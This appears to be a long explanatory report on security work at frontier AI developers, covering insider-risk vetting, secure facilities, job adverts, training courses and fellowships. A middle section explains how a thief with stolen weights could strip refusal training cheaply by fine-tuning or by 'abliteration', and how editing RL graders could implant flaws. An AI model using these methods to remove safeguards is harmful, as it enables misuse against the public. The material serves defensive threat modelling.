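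Some spies may try to get into AI companies by applying for jobs. In its stock-market filing before its November listing, Anthropic said that "individuals seeking employment under false identities" had targeted it and that it expected more. It also warned that states and competitors could pressure people after they join. Amazon has flagged nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives to get jobs, according to the news site Nextgov. DiMolfetta (2026) reports on the same site, in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, that the agency is now working with AI companies on the problem.

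*The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) cites Revelio Labs workforce data showing that Anthropic had hired 33 people for counter-intelligence work by mid-November, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI had hired 22, up from nine the year before, and Nvidia had hired 16. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. A former Secret Service agent who now runs a risk-management firm told Reuters that demand for experienced people exceeds supply.

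### How an insider-risk programme works

An insider-risk programme tries to prevent harm from people who have legitimate access, whether they are malicious, under pressure or careless. The Industry Security Assurance Centre's *Personnel Reliability Framework* (2021), UK government guidance for industry, covers screening, ongoing checks, monitoring, investigation, discipline, governance and security culture. An AI developer could use it when hiring an engineer to maintain its checkpoint storage, for example.

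Vetting starts with checks on the engineer's identity, qualifications and past jobs, and on whether the person who turns up for work is the one who did the interview. These checks should stop many applicants with false identities, but they won't stop a real engineer whom a foreign service has recruited. To find that person, the developer would have to look into debts, foreign ties and possible grounds for blackmail.

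Access depends on a person's vetting and job. An engineer may need the storage system, for example, but not the training code or the executive floor. The company also has to remove old permissions when people change teams, or long-serving employees gradually gain access to nearly everything.

**Monitoring** combines records from different parts of the company. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), a Chinese article on OpenAI's and Anthropic's job advertisements, lists the main tools. One gathers security logs from across the company, another watches for sensitive data leaving, and a third flags behaviour unusual for the person. Personnel records matter too because, according to NIST, some insider crimes follow a pattern of disgruntlement and conflict with colleagues. A late-night visit, an odd download and a dispute with a manager may each mean nothing alone, and without a joint team nobody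 would see all three. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues therefore has the programme coordinate information security, personnel security, physical security, legal staff and human resources.

An **investigation** has to establish whether an alert has an innocent explanation, and it usually does. The company may suspend the engineer's access in the meantime. Anthropic's internal risk investigators handle a case from the first alert to the end, conduct "sensitive interviews" with staff, and use Claude to speed up the work. OpenAI wants its senior investigator to have at least eight years' experience and a US security clearance, and to run cases that last for months. The base salary is $230,400 to $500,000. In early 2024, OpenAI asked for three years' experience and offered $140,000 to $275,000.

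Departure is risky because people who plan to leave may start collecting material. The developer closes accounts, takes back devices and reviews recent downloads, but these steps don't cover what the engineer remembers. A contract can forbid the engineer from disclosing it, but California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters, generally doesn't enforce agreements not to work for a competitor.

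### Five levels of staff

The US government sorts national security posts into three levels by how much damage the holder could do, under eCFR's *Sensitivity level designations and investigative requirements*. Thiergart and colleagues use five, called SenL-1 to SenL-5, and assign one to every job in the company:

| Level | What the SL5 draft requires |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Ordinary corporate access. A background disclosure form, periodic criminal checks, account audits, a confidentiality agreement and consent to monitoring |
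| SenL-2 | The same kinds of agreement and monitoring as SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Also reporting of foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also interviews with the employee and references, notice of travel, and acceptance of two-person approval |
| SenL-5 | For custodians of the weights. Also intensive monitoring, special rules for custodians and restrictions after leaving |

Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the long form that applicants for US clearances complete about their relatives, finances, foreign contacts and past. The developer rescreens people every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. Because these intervals differ so little, most of the extra protection at SenL-5 has to come from interviews, monitoring and limits on what people can do alone.

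The draft's escort rule could cause trouble. Only SenL-5 staff may enter secure areas, called Red Zones, without an escort, and two authorised people must always be present. Every computer on the SL5 network must be in a Red Zone, including those that researchers use in remote offices, so a researcher at a lower level would need an escort all day. If 1,000 people worked on the network and 100 of them were custodians, each custodian would have to escort nine colleagues.

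The developer could clear far more people to SenL-5, but this would weaken the idea of a small, heavily vetted group. The SL5 Task Force's *PS-3 Personnel Screening*, an undated working page from the same project, refers instead to unescorted access to the weight enclaves. A rule limited to the enclaves would be much less burdensome.

### Rooms that hold secrets

The draft takes its building requirements from ICD 705, the US intelligence community's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive classified material. The floor, walls and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, with no gaps around pipes and cables. The draft bans windows unless a safety code requires them, and those windows must stay shut and be shielded. Soundproofing must keep anyone outside from understanding even loud speech.

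Equipment can also leak secrets through its radio emissions and power use, which are the same side channels that hardware specialists study in chips. Someone outside the room with a sensitive receiver or access to the power line might be able to reconstruct part of what a machine is doing. The US government calls protection against this TEMPEST. In a Red Zone, shielding blocks radio signals, special equipment evens out the power draw, and everything connects by cable.

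Guards must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if the room's material is locked in approved containers, or within five if it is not. A running cluster can't be kept in a locked container, so the five-minute limit would presumably apply to a data centre.

Facility security officers from the defence industry have built and run such rooms, but these were usually offices and small server rooms. A large cluster needs a lot of power and cooling, and the barrier has to stay intact wherever a pipe or duct enters. Thiergart and colleagues expect that AI data centres may need additions to the government's rules.

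A government official accredits a classified room, but the SL5 draft gives that job to the developer's own security chief or site security manager. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this self-certification gives meaningful assurance. Someone who has worked under outside inspectors may be uneasy about approving a building that the company is impatient to use.

A room like this should have made it harder for an engineer who wasn't allowed in to plant a recorder, but it would do much less to stop an executive who belonged in the meeting from repeating what they heard.

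### What former officials contribute

Knowledge of state attackers is the most specialised skill that people with defence and intelligence experience bring to AI companies. According to Huxiu, Anthropic's advertisement for a threat-intelligence engineer requires five years' experience and demonstrable, deep knowledge of a particular state or criminal hacking group. The engineer turns that knowledge into detection rules and searches Anthropic's systems for traces of attackers. The job pays $320,000 to $405,000 and also requires production-quality Python, so an analyst who has only written reports would have to learn to program.

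People from classified projects also know how to do compartmented work, in which each person learns only the part of a project that their job requires. OpenAI's divided offices and Meta's restricted building apply the same idea. It is hard to divide the work so that teams can still find each other's mistakes, and someone who has worked under such restrictions will have seen it done badly.

Counter-intelligence officers know how spies begin recruiting people. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI operative quoted by Ma, says a spy rarely starts by asking for secrets. The first contact may be at a conference or on a dating app. Warning signs include persistent questions about sensitive work and a relationship that moves unusually fast. Staff who know these signs may report an approach while it still seems harmless.

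Executives are harder to protect. A security recruiter quoted by Huxiu says that company security teams have no veto and that executives do as they like. An intelligence officer used to seeing colleagues lose access over an unreported relationship may find this lack of authority the strangest part of the new job.

Experience with classified networks carries over more directly. ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with clearances, describes a hypothetical secure government AI project that copies the segmentation and auditing of those networks. People who have run them know how to install updates without an internet connection and move files across a network boundary, two tasks that few engineers at online companies have had to do.

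### Clearances, records and foreign researchers

A former intelligence officer who joins an AI company can't use the government's clearance system to vet colleagues. RAND explains that a person can get a clearance only if a US agency sponsors them and their official duties require classified information. An AI developer can't issue one. An officer who already holds a clearance may know of a threat but be unable to tell colleagues who don't have one.

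Private investigators also have less information than government ones. They can check court records, credit reports and references, but not intelligence files. Lying on the SF-86, the government's security clearance questionnaire, is a crime, but an applicant who lies on a company's version may only lose the job. Huxiu reports that Verkada's security chief, a former State Department official, recommends financial checks and, where necessary, lie-detector tests. But since 1988, US law has barred most private employers from screening applicants with such tests.

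California's law on investigative reports also complicates vetting. An employer that uses an outside firm to prepare one must disclose what the inquiry covers, get the applicant's consent and offer a copy. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites Senate testimony that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because the company would have to show its counter-intelligence assessment to a suspected agent.

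Citizenship is a larger obstacle. The US normally grants clearances only to citizens, but about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. Among those publishing at leading AI conferences in 2024, 38% had taken their first degree in China. A developer that hired only people eligible for a clearance would exclude much of the field. Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled what would count as equivalent screening for non-US citizens or for offices in other countries.

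Under US rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as exporting it to that person's country, so employing foreign staff can also create an export problem. Defence contractors handle this with technology control plans, which set out who may see which technology. An AI developer would have to adapt these plans, because a model can produce controlled information that wasn't in any file. Just Security recommends that AI developers log what employees ask internal models and what the models answer, rather than which files people open, as other industries do.

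In June 2026, the Commerce Department required a licence for any foreign national to use two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic suspended access worldwide, including for its own foreign employees, until the department lifted the controls on June 30. An export-compliance specialist from a defence company would have recognised this kind of rule, but probably would not have seen one cut off a company's own researchers from its main product overnight.

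Secrecy also conflicts with how researchers work. Someone who finds that a training method fails can save another team weeks by telling them, but compartmentalisation may keep the two teams from knowing they have the same problem. People who join weapons programmes expect such limits, but many AI researchers come from universities, where they built careers on publishing.

### Whether private vetting can be enough

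Thiergart and colleagues call their five levels the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but they don't know whether that is enough for SL5. On its later working page, the task force offers a choice between the five levels and a formal partnership in which the government investigates and decides. The task force calls the partnership the stronger option, though the arrangement may need new legal authority.

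In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's original study of weight security, proposes that US agencies develop screening for AI staff with sensitive access and speed up clearances for key people in the industry. This might require exceptions to employment law, for which he cites the nuclear industry as a precedent. Just Security points to a June 2026 presidential memorandum that lists personnel vetting among the ways agencies can help willing AI companies. The government could keep the sensitive information to itself and give the developer only a recommendation about access.

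Government vetting has failed badly too. Aldrich Ames, who sold CIA secrets to Moscow, and Edward Snowden, who leaked NSA files, both had top secret clearances. Security also depends heavily on what happens after hiring, as the OpenAI case shows. Prosecutors say the engineer's contact with the Saudi royal continued throughout 2025 and 2026. He joined in July 2025, so a thorough check might have found the contact, but a private investigator couldn't have read the WhatsApp messages. If the allegations are true, OpenAI caught him because someone found the device and the cameras had recorded him.

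Private vetting can probably detect most false identities and some financial pressure. This is useful at SL3, and security assessments reportedly put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below that level. Private vetting is unlikely to expose an agent whom a capable state has spent years preparing. The main uncertainty is how much government records would help, and the evidence on that is mostly classified. Until developers have access to those records, two-person approval and limits on copying matter more, because they still work when vetting misses someone.

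### Privacy, fairness and recruitment

People being vetted are asked for details they would normally keep from an employer, which makes the records a target. In 2015, the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-investigation records on 21.5 million people. A foreign intelligence service could use a developer's records to find staff with debts or family abroad. Huxiu reports that a security company in Anthropic's bug-hunting programme got into employees' pay information through third-party software in less than 12 hours. A developer that collects "Private SF-86" forms would have to protect them almost as carefully as the weights.

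Just Security proposes matching the checks to the job. Most staff would be checked only for immigration status and against government watchlists. People who use unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities would get a closer review, and the few who can move weights or disable safeguards would get the closest. This is less intrusive than the SL5 draft, which would have everyone fill in the long form. Thiergart and colleagues could object that a spy might take an ordinary job and then move up, but the company could ask for the form when that person changes roles.

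Employment decisions are harder to make fairly when the reasons are secret. An engineer with parents in China may lose a job because of a government recommendation that neither the engineer nor the employer can examine. US rules on defence exports partly address the fairness problem. For some transfers, nationality alone isn't a bar, and the employer looks for contacts that suggest a risk, such as regular travel or continuing business ties. But an immigrant with close relatives abroad will have more of these contacts than someone whose family lives nearby, so even a test based on behaviour is more likely to count against the immigrant. An appeal to someone outside the security team would help if that person could see the evidence.

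Strict vetting may also drive away the people a developer needs. Just Security warns that treating every foreign researcher as a suspect would push talent abroad, with China as the main alternative. Supporters of stricter checks can reply that one successful spy could give a rival the work of hundreds of researchers. Graded vetting seems better because it limits the strictest checks to a few jobs, but it only works if the developer keeps that number small.

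An insider-risk programme depends on employees reporting a strange approach or a colleague in trouble, and they are less likely to do so if they think the team they report to is looking for reasons to fire them. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Huxiu, relaying other press reports, says that the security team had opened the researchers' own phones during a leak inquiry and found disappearing messages to an outside researcher. The three denied leaking and wrote that the sudden dismissals were destroying a culture of openness. OpenAI says it didn't fire them for raising safety concerns.

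## The machine learning knowledge that security professionals need to learn

How much machine learning a newcomer needs to know depends on the role. An investigator can ask an engineer about a missing laptop without knowing how the engineer trains models, but has to know what normal research looks like to judge whether the engineer's overnight jobs on the cluster looked suspicious. Recent job adverts give a rough idea of how much knowledge employers require.

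### What employers ask for

In a sample of 16 security job adverts that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had online in 2026, two listed machine learning knowledge among the main qualifications, five listed it as a bonus and nine did not list it.

Both jobs that require machine learning knowledge involve looking for weaknesses in AI systems. Google DeepMind's *Senior Security Engineer, Agentic Red Team, DeepMind* (2026) requires experience with language model architectures and with exploits such as prompt injection, which hides instructions in text that a model reads. OpenAI's *Security Researcher, Trusted Computing and Cryptography* requires fluency in every layer from training data to accelerators, and the ability to find attacks that cross several of them.

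In other adverts, machine learning knowledge is preferred but not required. OpenAI calls familiarity with AI security "nice-to-have but valuable" for its *Security Engineer, Agent Security*. For its *Security Labs Engineer*, who runs six-month security experiments, Anthropic prefers someone with enough experience to discuss with researchers what their work needs. Anthropic also prefers earlier work on AI infrastructure for its *Offensive Hardware Security Engineer, Platform Security* (2026). OpenAI prefers its *Hardware Platform Security Architect* to be familiar with low-precision computing, the arithmetic AI chips do on numbers stored in few bits. It treats an AI background as a bonus for its *Offensive Security Agent Engineer* but expects applicants to have built AI agents. If that counts as machine learning knowledge, the number of adverts that require it rises to three.

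Some of the nine job postings that list no machine learning qualifications are for work very close to the model weights. OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Infrastructure Security* lists checkpoint encryption among the projects, and Anthropic's *Staff+ Software Security Engineer* (2026) includes designing the systems that protect weights. Neither the May version of Anthropic's *Senior Software Security Engineer* nor the September version (Anthropic, 2026) mentions machine learning, though both list a passion for AI safety.

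Three more roles concern secure boot, machine identity and attestation: OpenAI's *Systems Software Engineer, Security, First Party Hardware* and *Security Engineer, Host Assurance*, and Anthropic's *Security Software Engineer, Platform Integration*. The rest are for people who detect and investigate attacks. OpenAI wants someone who can adapt familiar methods to AI infrastructure for its *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* role, and asks for experience with Kubernetes and cloud platforms for its *Security Engineer, Detection and Response* role. Anthropic counts knowledge of the AI sector's risks as a plus for its *Insider Risk Investigator* role.

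The month below is when the employer posted or last updated the advert or, for undated ones, a month when it was online.

| Job | Employer | 2026 | Base pay, $ thousand | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic red team | Google DeepMind | July | 174–253 | Required |
| Security researcher | OpenAI | August (closed) | 324–490 | Required |
| Offensive security agents | OpenAI | July | 347–490 | Preferred |
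| Security Labs | Anthropic | June | 405–485 | Preferred |
| Agent security | OpenAI | December | 266–445 | Preferred |
| Offensive hardware security | Anthropic | August | 320–405 | Preferred |
| Hardware architect | OpenAI | August | 293–490 | Preferred |
| Infrastructure security | OpenAI | September | 266–445 | None |
| Senior software security | Anthropic | September | 320–405 | None |
| Staff software security | Anthropic | August | 405–485 | None |
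| Insider threat detection | OpenAI | September | 266–385 | None |
| Detection and response | OpenAI | June | 293–385 | None |
| Security of own hardware | OpenAI | November | 230–385 | None |
| Host assurance | OpenAI | September | 266–445 | None |
| Insider risk investigation | Anthropic | April | 245–305 | None |
| Platform integration | Anthropic | May | 405 | None |

Machine learning knowledge doesn't seem to raise the advertised pay. OpenAI offers the same range for agent security, where it prefers that knowledge, as for infrastructure security and host assurance, where it doesn't ask for any. Anthropic advertises two similar pairs of jobs. This is weak evidence, because pay ranges mostly follow seniority. Interviews don't seem to add a machine learning requirement that the adverts leave out. Anthropic's guide for candidates lists coding, system design and a discussion of a past technical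 project, but no machine learning test.

The sample isn't random. Nine adverts come from OpenAI and one from Google DeepMind, so the proportions are weak evidence about Google DeepMind. The sample also leaves out research jobs, which tend to require more machine learning knowledge. Anthropic lists machine learning experience as a main qualification for a researcher who designs cybersecurity tasks for training models. For an engineer who builds safeguards against misuse, Google DeepMind prefers a doctorate, equivalent experience or publications, and also mentions projects that involve training and fine-tuning language models. Work against distillation can also be a research job, as in Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist / Engineer, Model Threat Defense* role, which is in the company's security and privacy research team.

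### Whether the experts disagree

80,000 Hours tells security professionals that most jobs require little or no knowledge of AI at the start, and that they can teach themselves what they need, which is mostly conceptual. Chaver, by contrast, says the field's main shortages include people who have worked in depth with machine learning systems.

80,000 Hours and Chaver are mostly describing different jobs. The 80,000 Hours advice is about getting hired, and the nine adverts that don't ask for machine learning knowledge support it. Chaver asks what it would take to solve unsolved problems, and much of that work would happen outside the frontier developers. A security engineer at Anthropic who doesn't understand inference can ask the people who run it, but an engineer at a start-up that wants to sell Anthropic a new way of protecting inference has no such colleagues and may build something Anthropic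 can't use. Chaver says these outside organisations need security engineers who can work across all the machine learning software and hardware, plus advice from someone who knows how the developers operate.

80,000 Hours also agrees with her about the most sought-after candidates. It says that people with both deep security experience and a real understanding of machine learning are rare and among those in greatest demand.

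Chaver and 80,000 Hours may still disagree about who should make the move. Chaver lists security engineers and machine learning engineers separately, so a machine learning engineer who learned security could help with the shortage she describes. 80,000 Hours thinks the problems are too urgent to wait for AI specialists to develop a security mindset. The adverts can't settle this because they all come from developers, not the outside organisations Chaver has in mind.

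### A week in Singapore

The AI Security Bootcamp is one of the few courses designed for people making this move. Its organisers planned to hold the second bootcamp in Singapore from April 20 to 26, 2026, for 10 to 12 people with at least five years of hands-on security experience. Participants needed no background in AI and paid only for their travel.

| Day | Main subjects |
|---|---|
| 1 | Threats from thieves, saboteurs and misaligned models |
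| 2 | Fooling image models, backdoors, fine-tuning attacks, extraction, watermarks |
| 3 | Jailbreaks, prompt injection, safeguard classifiers, model editing |
| 4 | Container exploits, isolating GPUs, confidential computing, sandboxes |
| 5 | Protecting weights, formal methods, rogue deployments |
| 6 | Data centres, a threat model of the whole system, staff security |
| 7 | AI control, chip supply chains, checking compliance with treaties |

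Only days 2 and 3 are mainly about how models behave. The other five start from subjects that security professionals know, such as containers and hardware. The organisers assign the fundamentals of machine learning as preparatory work, so participants learn them on their own.

The first bootcamp instead taught security to AI safety researchers and engineers, over four weeks in London in August 2025. According to *Apply to the AI Security Bootcamp*, participants spent most of each day programming in pairs and the last week on a project, such as replicating a major cyberattack in a controlled environment. The difference in length fits the view that security is harder to learn than AI, but it mostly reflects the organisers' judgement and how deeply they wanted to cover the subject. A week is enough to learn which attacks exist, but probably not enough to become the person Chaver is looking for.

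### A course of study, from text to clusters

The published syllabus also covers little of how developers train and serve their models day to day. A newcomer could fill that gap by studying seven subjects in order, because each makes the later ones easier to follow.

Security professionals first need to learn how a transformer, the design behind most large language models, produces text. The model splits the prompt into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers. In every layer, a step called attention updates each token's list using the lists of earlier tokens, and another step then processes each list separately. After the last layer scores the possible next tokens, the serving software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

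A tester who doesn't know that model outputs vary randomly may close a valid vulnerability report because the attack failed when they tried it. If an attack works 2% of the time, a tester who tries it ten times has an 82% chance of never seeing it work, and needs 149 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it once. OpenAI lists this problem among its security researcher's main technical challenges, and its remedy includes fixing the random seed so that a run can be repeated.

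The training loop comes next, including reinforcement learning, where a program often scores the model's output. A security team might guard the weights closely but let hundreds of people edit these graders. Someone who changed a grader to reward code with a particular flaw could teach the model to write that flaw without accessing the weights, much as an attacker can by poisoning training data.

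The third subject is how engineers split a model across chips. They can give each accelerator a slice of every layer (tensor parallelism) or a few whole layers (pipeline parallelism), and they run copies of the whole arrangement side by side (data parallelism). Suppose an intruder copies the memory of one server, which has eight accelerators with 180 gigabytes each. If that server was answering customers' requests, it could have held all of a one-terabyte model. If it was training the same model, the weights and training state might take up 12 terabytes across at least nine servers, and the intruder may have only part of the model. An incident responder who doesn't know how the engineers split the model can't tell how bad the loss is.

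### Why a thief can remove safeguards cheaply

Fine-tuning is the fourth subject. 80,000 Hours warns that thieves could produce versions of a stolen model without its safeguards. The developer's classifiers don't come with the weights. The model is also trained to refuse dangerous requests, but a thief can undo this with fine-tuning, for a tiny fraction of what the original training cost.

A language model learns subjects like chemistry and programming from trillions of words of text. Developers then train it to refuse harmful requests, using far fewer examples, and this later training mostly changes which answers it gives. The knowledge is still in the weights, so someone who steals them only has to undo the refusal training.

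Whether a model refuses a dangerous request often depends on the first few tokens of its reply. Scores turn into probabilities exponentially, so a token whose score is higher by *d* is *eᵈ* times as likely. Suppose the model starts its reply with a refusal 99% of the time and with an answer 1% of the time. If each opening is a single token, the refusal's score is higher by ln 99, or only about 4.6.

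The thief collects requests paired with real answers and runs the ordinary training loop on them. Each step adjusts the weights to lower the model's score for the refusal and raise its score for the real answer. Models tend to use similar internal signals to refuse different requests, so training on examples about one subject can weaken refusals about others.

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token. For an invented model in which all trillion weights take part in every token, the comparison might look like this:

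| | Original training | Removing refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 20 trillion tokens | 1,000 examples of 500 tokens, three times |
| Operations | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 9 × 10¹⁸ |
| Accelerator time, at 400 trillion operations a second | 83 million hours | 6.25 hours |
| Cost at $2 an hour | $167 million | $12.50 |

A real attempt would cost more because the thief has to write the examples, load the model and try several settings. The figure of 1,000 examples is also a guess at how many would be enough. But even 1,000 times as much computing would cost only $12,500.

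Memory could be a bigger obstacle, because adjusting every weight requires the full training state. A common shortcut called LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small extra matrices beside them. For a 16,000 by 16,000 matrix, it might train one 16,000 by 16 matrix and one 16 by 16,000 matrix. These add 512,000 weights to the original 256 million, or 0.2%, so training might fit on a single server that can hold the model.

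The bootcamp also covers abliteration, which needs no training. The attacker runs the model on requests it refuses and requests it answers, averages the activations for each group, and subtracts one average from the other. The difference, scaled to length 1, is a direction *r* that indicates refusal. Replacing a weight matrix *W* with *W − rrᵀW* stops that matrix from adding anything in that direction, so later layers no longer receive the refusal signal.

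Neither method gives a model knowledge it never had. If the developer kept dangerous material out of the training data, the thief would have to train the model on that material, which takes much more data and expertise. Careless fine-tuning can also make a model worse at other tasks.

A risk assessor who doesn't know that a model's refusals can be removed may classify its weights wrongly. They might allow looser storage for the version that refuses dangerous requests than for the raw checkpoint, because they think its theft would do less harm. If a thief can remove the refusals in an afternoon, both versions need the same protection.

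### Number formats, caches and experiments

Number formats, the fifth subject, determine how much space the weights take up. A trillion weights fill two terabytes at 16 bits each but 500 gigabytes at four. Researchers often convert a model to a shorter format so that it runs on cheaper hardware. The converted file also has a different hash, so a data-loss tool that looks for the official file's hash, or for transfers of a terabyte or more, would miss the four-bit copy.

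The sixth is the cache that serving software uses. The software saves two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every token in every layer, so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for each new token. With 100 layers, 1,024 numbers per list and two bytes per number, the cache takes about 410 kilobytes per token, or 41 gigabytes for a conversation of 100,000 tokens. The software may move the cache to ordinary disks to save accelerator memory, or reuse it to save computing time when another request begins with the same text.

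An engineer who thinks of a cache as harmless temporary data might leave the disks that store it unencrypted, although it contains customers' conversations in another form. If customers share a cache, an attacker can also test guesses about other people's prompts by timing the replies, because a reply starts sooner when someone else has recently sent the same opening text.

The last subject is how researchers run experiments, which they usually do in batches. A researcher might test 20 settings with three random seeds each, leave the 60 short jobs running overnight, and throw most of the results away. A detection rule designed for office workers would flag one account opening the same checkpoint 60 times at 2 a.m. An analyst who doesn't recognise the pattern could suspend a researcher for ordinary work, or get so many of these alerts that they start ignoring them.

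This subject is hard to learn from a book. Engineers in Anthropic's Security Labs work alongside the research teams to find out which parts of the research break under extreme security controls, and record the results in a "pain-point registry". A newcomer in a more ordinary security job could learn a lot by spending a day watching a researcher work.

### A practical test

A newcomer can check their understanding by training and serving a small open model, then writing a threat model for it. A model with a billion weights takes up two gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, or around 12 gigabytes with its training state, so it fits on one rented accelerator. Renting it for thirty hours at $2 an hour would cost $60.

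The newcomer would fine-tune the model, stop the job halfway and resume it from a checkpoint. They would then convert the fine-tuned model to eight bits and serve it to two users with a shared cache. They could rent a second accelerator for a day to practise splitting the model across both. The threat model should list every copy of the weights, who or what can change each one, and what an attacker would gain from it.

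Someone who trains models should review the result for mistakes about how the system works, and a security colleague should check whether the list of threats leads to sensible priorities. To expose gaps quickly, they could ask which files a thief would need to continue training the model rather than just run it, and who could change the model's behaviour without write access to the weights.

The bootcamp includes a similar exercise, in which participants write a threat model for an AI system on the first day, then attack and defend that system later in the week. No employer in the sample asks for such a project, but it would give candidates something relevant to present in Anthropic's interviews, which include a discussion of a technical project of their choice. It wouldn't teach them much about scale, since two accelerators almost never fail and no one else is waiting to use them.

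### What AI is doing to the work

While security professionals learn about AI, models are taking over some of the work that used to require skilled specialists, such as finding software flaws. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic delayed the release of Mythos in April 2026 after the model found vulnerabilities and ways to exploit them in every major operating system and web browser.

OpenAI wants agents to do most of its repeatable security testing. They would continuously search its cloud systems, web applications and employees' computers for flaws, confirm that each one is exploitable, help fix it and check the fix. Human experts would approve dangerous actions, correct the agents, and concentrate on automation and the reviews where their judgement matters most. The pay of up to $490,000 suggests that OpenAI is serious about building these agents, though a job advert can't show how well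 they work.

Six of the 16 adverts mention using AI to do security work, and three of those ask for no machine learning knowledge. OpenAI, for instance, wants people in detection and response who enjoy "directing" AI tools more than doing everything by hand. Directing AI tools is a separate skill from knowing how a model works, and a security professional can practise it in their current job.

Employers still look to people mostly for judgement and the ability to get things done across a company. OpenAI's agent-building job requires knowing which attack paths are worth pursuing. Anthropic warns applicants for its offensive hardware security job that filing a ticket isn't enough, and that they have to make sure each flaw is fixed and never comes back. For platform integration, Anthropic wants someone who can distinguish what a vendor's specification claims from what the hardware can be relied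 on to do. Its insider-risk investigators need three to five years' experience interviewing people.

AI may soon automate some of these skills. The role in the same OpenAI advert involves turning experts' workflows and intuition into tools, and building agents that learn from experts' corrections.

Agents also create security work. They need identities, permissions and monitoring, as employees do, but they can run for hours and act on many systems at once. Anthropic's identity team is adapting its access systems for agents, and OpenAI has a dedicated agent security team. This work draws directly on experience with access management and isolation, and it may partly offset the loss of routine testing work.

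The effect on people at the start of their careers could be worse. Eight of the adverts set a minimum level of experience, which is always five years or more. These developers may never have hired many juniors, so the figures don't show that AI has reduced such hiring. But many security professionals learned their judgement by doing the repeatable testing that OpenAI wants to give to agents. If other companies do the same, it is unclear how newcomers will gain the experience these jobs require.

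## Fellowships for experienced security professionals

A security engineer with ten years' experience may still have no AI work to show an employer. Fellowships can fill that gap with a research project lasting a few months, under a mentor who already works in the field. Four organisations run programmes that suit security professionals: the Heron AI Security Initiative, Anthropic, the Cambridge research organisation ERA, and MATS, a non-profit that trains AI safety researchers.

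### A fellowship for people who keep their jobs

Heron's fellowship is the easiest to combine with a job. In the first round, fellows worked remotely for four months and chose to work between 8 and 30 hours a week, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Heron AI Security Fellowship*. They needed a strong background in cybersecurity or cryptography but no experience with AI. Heron ran the fellowship with Apart Research, which organises AI safety research projects, and offered shared workspaces in London, Tel Aviv and San Francisco.

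Fellows joined small teams with expert advisers and had to produce publishable results, an open-source prototype or a technical report. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *AI Security Fellowship*, a second listing for the same round, gives three project areas: the security of AI infrastructure, attacks on models, and technical AI governance, including ways to check what developers do with their chips.

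On Apart Research's form, applicants ranked three projects from a list rather than proposing their own, and gave their years of experience and the hours they could spare. This helps someone who knows security well but can't yet tell which AI problems are worth four months of work. By its own account, Apart usually picks fellows more slowly, through a 48-hour hackathon and then a trial project of four to six weeks. The Heron form requires a work sample instead.

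The pay was $1,000 to $2,000 per milestone, plus conference travel and prizes for the best papers. The listings don't give the number of milestones. If there were three at $2,000 each, a fellow would earn about $43 an hour working 8 hours a week and less than $12 an hour working 30, so few experienced engineers would do it for the money.

A shorter version of Heron's fellowship seems to have followed. The *Research Fellowship* listing on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, with a deadline of July 8, 2026, describes three months of team research on securing frontier AI, with expert mentors, computing resources and conference travel. The listing doesn't name the organiser, but the description closely matches Heron's. It also doesn't mention a stipend, though a listing this short could easily have left one out.

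None of the three listings gives the size of a cohort, the advisers' names or the jobs that fellows got afterwards. The two for the first round appeared before the projects began, so they couldn't have covered results. An applicant should ask Heron for the first cohort's papers and for two or three former fellows to talk to. (One way to meet the organisers is the AI Security Bootcamp, whose security lead, Nitzan Shulman, is Heron's head of cyber security, according to AISB.)

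### The four programmes compared

| | Heron | Anthropic | ERA | MATS systems security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Experienced security or cryptography specialists | Fluent Python programmers with the right to work in the US, UK or Canada | People able to work on security, hardware or verification | People with real depth in security or systems engineering |
| Time | 8–30 hours a week for four months; three months in the mid-2026 call | 40 hours a week for four months | "Intensive"; length not listed | 12 weeks |
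| Pay | $1,000–2,000 per milestone; none mentioned in mid-2026 | $3,850 a week in the US, £2,310 in the UK, C$4,300 in Canada | Funding; amount not listed | $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel |
| Place | Remote | Berkeley, London, or remote within the three countries | Cambridge, UK | Berkeley or London; remote by exception |
| Output | Paper, prototype or technical report | Public output, such as a paper | Research or engineering project | Audit, specification, prototype defence, attack demonstration or verification proposal |
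| Applications, early December 2026 | Last listed deadline was July 8 | Rolling; the deadline for January was October 18 | Last listed deadline was July 29 | Open December 17 for next summer |

Only MATS has an upcoming date, and it lists its summer cohort as running from June 1 to August 20, 2027. The table gives the terms MATS published for its winter cohort, which starts in January. Anthropic takes applications all year, so someone who missed October can still apply for a later cohort.

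ERA will probably run its residency again, since its *Careers* page from late November lists the residency among its regular programmes. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Residency, Frontier AI Security* mentions funding, computing resources, travel and visa support, but gives no amounts. ERA's separate AI fellowship pays £10,000, which is a rough guide to the residency's funding.

MATS has the longest application process. Applications for the winter cohort were due by September 6, and offers went out in early to mid-November. According to MATS, applicants in between wrote two long answers, took a 20-minute reasoning test and chose the mentors they wanted, and many also did interviews or work tests for those mentors.

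### Protecting developers or finding flaws with AI

As with job adverts, a fellowship in "AI security" isn't always about protecting AI developers. Anthropic's call for applications due by January 12, 2026 was mostly about using AI to defend ordinary software. Anthropic pointed out that Claude could beat human teams in some hacking competitions, and asked for people to "accelerate defensive use of AI to secure code and infrastructure".

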